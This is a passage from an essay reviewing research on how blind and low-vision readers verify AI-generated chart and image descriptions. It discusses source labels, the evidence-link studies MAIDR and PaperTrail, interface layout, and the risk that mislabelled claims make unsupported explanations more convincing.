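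This example is one of the best arguments for evidence links, though it doesn't involve a chart. If the app had also read out "10/01", the listener could have noticed the ambiguity without seeing the page. A chart description could likewise give the relevant table row or caption passage next to the interpretation. A cause added by the model usually sounds as fluent as the October deadline did, so the listener needs some other sign that the model has gone beyond its input.

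Participants disagreed about whether the apps should report how certain they were. One thought an accuracy figure would save time, because if it was low they would know to find a person to read the document. Another preferred words such as "possible" at the exact part of the document that was in doubt. A third objected that an app can't calculate its accuracy without the original to compare against. A fourth had no interest in the information, because for them the app either worked or didn't.

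The third participant's objection is weaker against source labels. A system needs knowledge about the world to estimate how likely an explanation is to be true, but it needs only the data table to check whether the explanation appears there. The fourth participant's objection applies equally to both kinds of label, since a reader who wants a quick answer may not care where each part of it came from.

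Some participants also wanted to challenge the output. The person who had rung the wrong extension told Be My AI about the mistake and received an apology. Another tried to correct the app after it described their white cane in a photograph as a hiking pole. When they asked which of the two it was, the app again said it was a hiking pole. Participants who used the apps many times a day also didn't want constant requests for feedback, and one thought companies should pay users for providing it.

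Alharbi and colleagues recruited frequent users of these apps through the National Federation of the Blind. People who had stopped using the apps, or had only just started, may check output differently. Most of the apps also predated multimodal models, and fluent answers were still fairly new to the participants. One worried that people would more readily believe a system that sounded human.

### Checking a model's answer about a chart

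Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *MAIDR Meets AI*, studied chart reading directly. They extended MAIDR, a system that presents a chart's data as text, braille and *sonification* (tones that represent data values). In an earlier study, *MAIDR* (2024), 11 blind participants used it to answer questions about four kinds of statistical chart, and it helped them interpret the charts accurately. Seo and colleagues' team, which included blind and low-vision members, added a language-model chat that showed several AI answers to each question side by side.

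Eight BLV participants used the extended system to interpret box plots. A box plot summarizes values by their median, quartiles and outliers, so a description can get several things wrong. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers recorded their actions and interviewed them. Participants combined the tones, text and chat in different ways. Some listened to the tones first and then asked the models specific questions, while others started with the text or the chat.

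Participants valued the explanations but knew that models can invent things. To check an answer, they compared it with the tones, compared the models' answers with one another, or asked the same question in different words. Those who knew more about data asked more precise questions and were better at noticing errors. Knowledge of data matters for labels too, because a pointer to the lower quartile is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what a quartile is. Some participants also found it mentally demanding to deal with several answers at once.

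Checking an answer against the tones is more reliable than checking it against another answer, because the tones come from the data, while the other answer comes from a model that may make the same mistake. Asking the same question again has a similar weakness. In Cochinescu's small test, agreement among repeated answers was only a modest guide to which were correct.

Blind and low-vision people already compare descriptions from different AI systems, because a single fluent description gives them few clues to what the model invented, misread or left out. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) work on making these comparisons useful in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Showing how the descriptions vary may help people judge which parts are reliable.

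GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.5 Flash's descriptions of the chart of female death rates differ on which lines spiked. Only Gemini's listed the United States, so a reader who heard both would know to check that line before repeating that it spiked.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret. All three models that Altman and Couch tested missed the inverted diamond prices every time, so a reader could not have found the right answer by comparing theirs. Models that have learned much the same history may all name COVID-19 as the cause of the spike. Their agreement may be some evidence that the explanation is true, but not that the chart supports it. Without source labels, a reader comparing answers could mistake shared background knowledge for information taken from the chart.

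### What detailed evidence links changed for sighted readers

Sighted readers can check a description against the chart, but the chart doesn't establish causes for them either. Some also infer causes themselves, like the survey participant who took Google's falling share price as a sign of a crisis at the company. An unlabeled causal claim could easily strengthen such a guess by seeming to confirm it.

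*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether links between claims and evidence make readers more careful, using a system that answers questions about scientific papers. The system divides the papers into claims in advance and finds passages that may support each one. It then divides the model's answer into claims and matches them with claims from the papers. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim and its evidence in a side panel. Teal cards show the relevant paper claims that the answer included, red cards show those it left out, and a bar shows the proportion it covered.

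The study compared PaperTrail with a simpler interface that displayed the exact source passage when a reader clicked on a sentence. Because both interfaces had evidence links, the results concern the effect of more detailed links and can't show the effect of adding links where there were none.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on papers about Mars exploration, one with each interface. The first task was to compare four papers, and the second was to defend one of them against likely criticism. The researchers varied which interface came first. After each task, participants rated their trust in the language model, their confidence in the edited text, and the interface's usability.

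The researchers measured behaviour separately, by how much of the draft survived. If *d* is the smallest number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version, and *n*<sub>draft</sub> and *n*<sub>final</sub> are the lengths of the two texts in words, then

reliance = 1 − *d* / max(*n*<sub>draft</sub>, *n*<sub>final</sub>)

The calculation ignores very common words, except negations such as "not", and treats different forms of a word as the same. A score of 1 means the participant made no changes that the measure counts.

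| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |

With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the model was about half a point lower than with the simpler interface, but they kept about as much of the draft. With the simpler interface, participants who trusted the model more also changed less of its text, with a correlation of 0.57. With PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06, so trust was barely related to how much participants edited.

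Time pressure probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and an answer to a new question took about 90 seconds. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote that it made them rely on the AI more. Others found the interface cluttered on a laptop screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that learning the system took attention away from editing. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in behaviour. People who used PaperTrail every day might also come to act more on what it shows them.

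Neither main measure shows whether the links improved readers' judgment. Lower trust is an improvement only if the earlier trust was too high, and the trust questions were about the model as a whole, not particular claims. The reliance score counts an edit the same way whether it removes an error or introduces one, so a reader who rejected only the unsupported claims might get the same score as one who rejected only the supported claims. The study therefore gives good evidence that detailed links can make people more wary, but not that they make people wary of the right claims.

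### Sources, explanations and layout

In their review of earlier experiments, Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations tended to make people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

A source label can contain an explanation or a link to evidence. GPT-5.4's note that finding a job was the tallest bar works like an explanation, because it gives the reader a reason to accept the model's DERIVED remark about economic insecurity. A link to the table row would show the reader that the row contains a percentage and nothing about insecurity. If Kim and colleagues' result applies to charts, the note could increase reliance on the claim while the link reduced it. None of the experiments described here tested that comparison.

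Other experiments in the same review tested warnings about uncertainty. Simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Marking individual words as uncertain reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on the model when it was right. Hedging every causal sentence in a description could similarly lead readers to discount good explanations along with bad ones.

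How an interface arranges evidence also matters. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check summaries against collections of documents. All three versions of their interface offered the same evidence links, but two spread the documents over a two-dimensional canvas and the third listed them. Both canvas layouts led to more accurate judgments overall and a lower workload than the list. The clearest gains came when people had to work out which documents were relevant.

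This makes it harder to apply results from sighted readers to blind readers. A screen reader presents content one item at a time, much like the list, so its users would lose the advantage of the canvas even if they had every link. A table they can navigate by row and column might restore some of that advantage, but this would need to be tested separately.

### The objections

The best argument for labels is that they can show, in a few words, that an explanation came from the model's memory. BLV readers can check a value or a trend against a table, tones or braille if the data are available, and they have developed good habits for doing so, but none of these methods shows where an explanation came from. Labels would also help the 19 blind readers in the 2021 study who wanted no interpretation at all, since they could skip the labeled text.

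The first drawback is longer listening time. The descriptions in Eliza and Rahman's study had about 14.5 labels each. If every label took six words to read aloud, as in the earlier example with inline tags, a description would be about 87 words longer. That would add roughly half a minute at 180 words a minute, and less at a faster setting. Sighted readers can glance past a tag, but a listener has to hear it or interrupt the speech. Labelling only causes and predictions would avoid most of the extra time, provided that readers knew what an unlabelled sentence meant.

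Readers may also ignore the labels. The PaperTrail participants were experienced researchers who mostly agreed that checking sources was important, but they still kept most of the model's text. Blind readers might pay more attention to labels because they can't glance at the chart, or less because the labels slow them down. The interviews support both possibilities, since some participants wanted to know exactly where an app was unsure and others only wanted an answer.

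Wrong labels are the most serious objection, because they can make an unsupported claim more convincing than it would be with no label. Let *u* be the share of a description's claims that go beyond the evidence, and *m* the share of those that the model wrongly labels DIRECT or DERIVED. If it labels all the supported claims correctly, the share of unsupported claims among those with an evidence label is

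*um* / (*um* + 1 − *u*)

Suppose 5 of 15 claims go beyond the chart, so *u* is one third. Without labels, a claim picked at random has a 33% chance of being unsupported. If the model mislabels one of the five, *m* is 0.2, and 1 of the 11 claims with an evidence label is unsupported, or 9%. If it mislabels three, the figure is 3 of 13, or 23%. The labels are useful in both cases, but a reader who stops checking claims marked DERIVED is more likely to accept the mislabelled ones than a reader who doubts the whole description.

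The value of *m* for chart descriptions is unknown because Eliza and Rahman did not validate the labels. The mislabelled claims are likely to be ones that sound as if they came from the chart, such as Gemini's explanation of Japan's falling death rates, which it labelled DERIVED. A blind reader with the data for those years could confirm everything in the label's note, but would have to notice that this confirmed only the fall, not the explanation.
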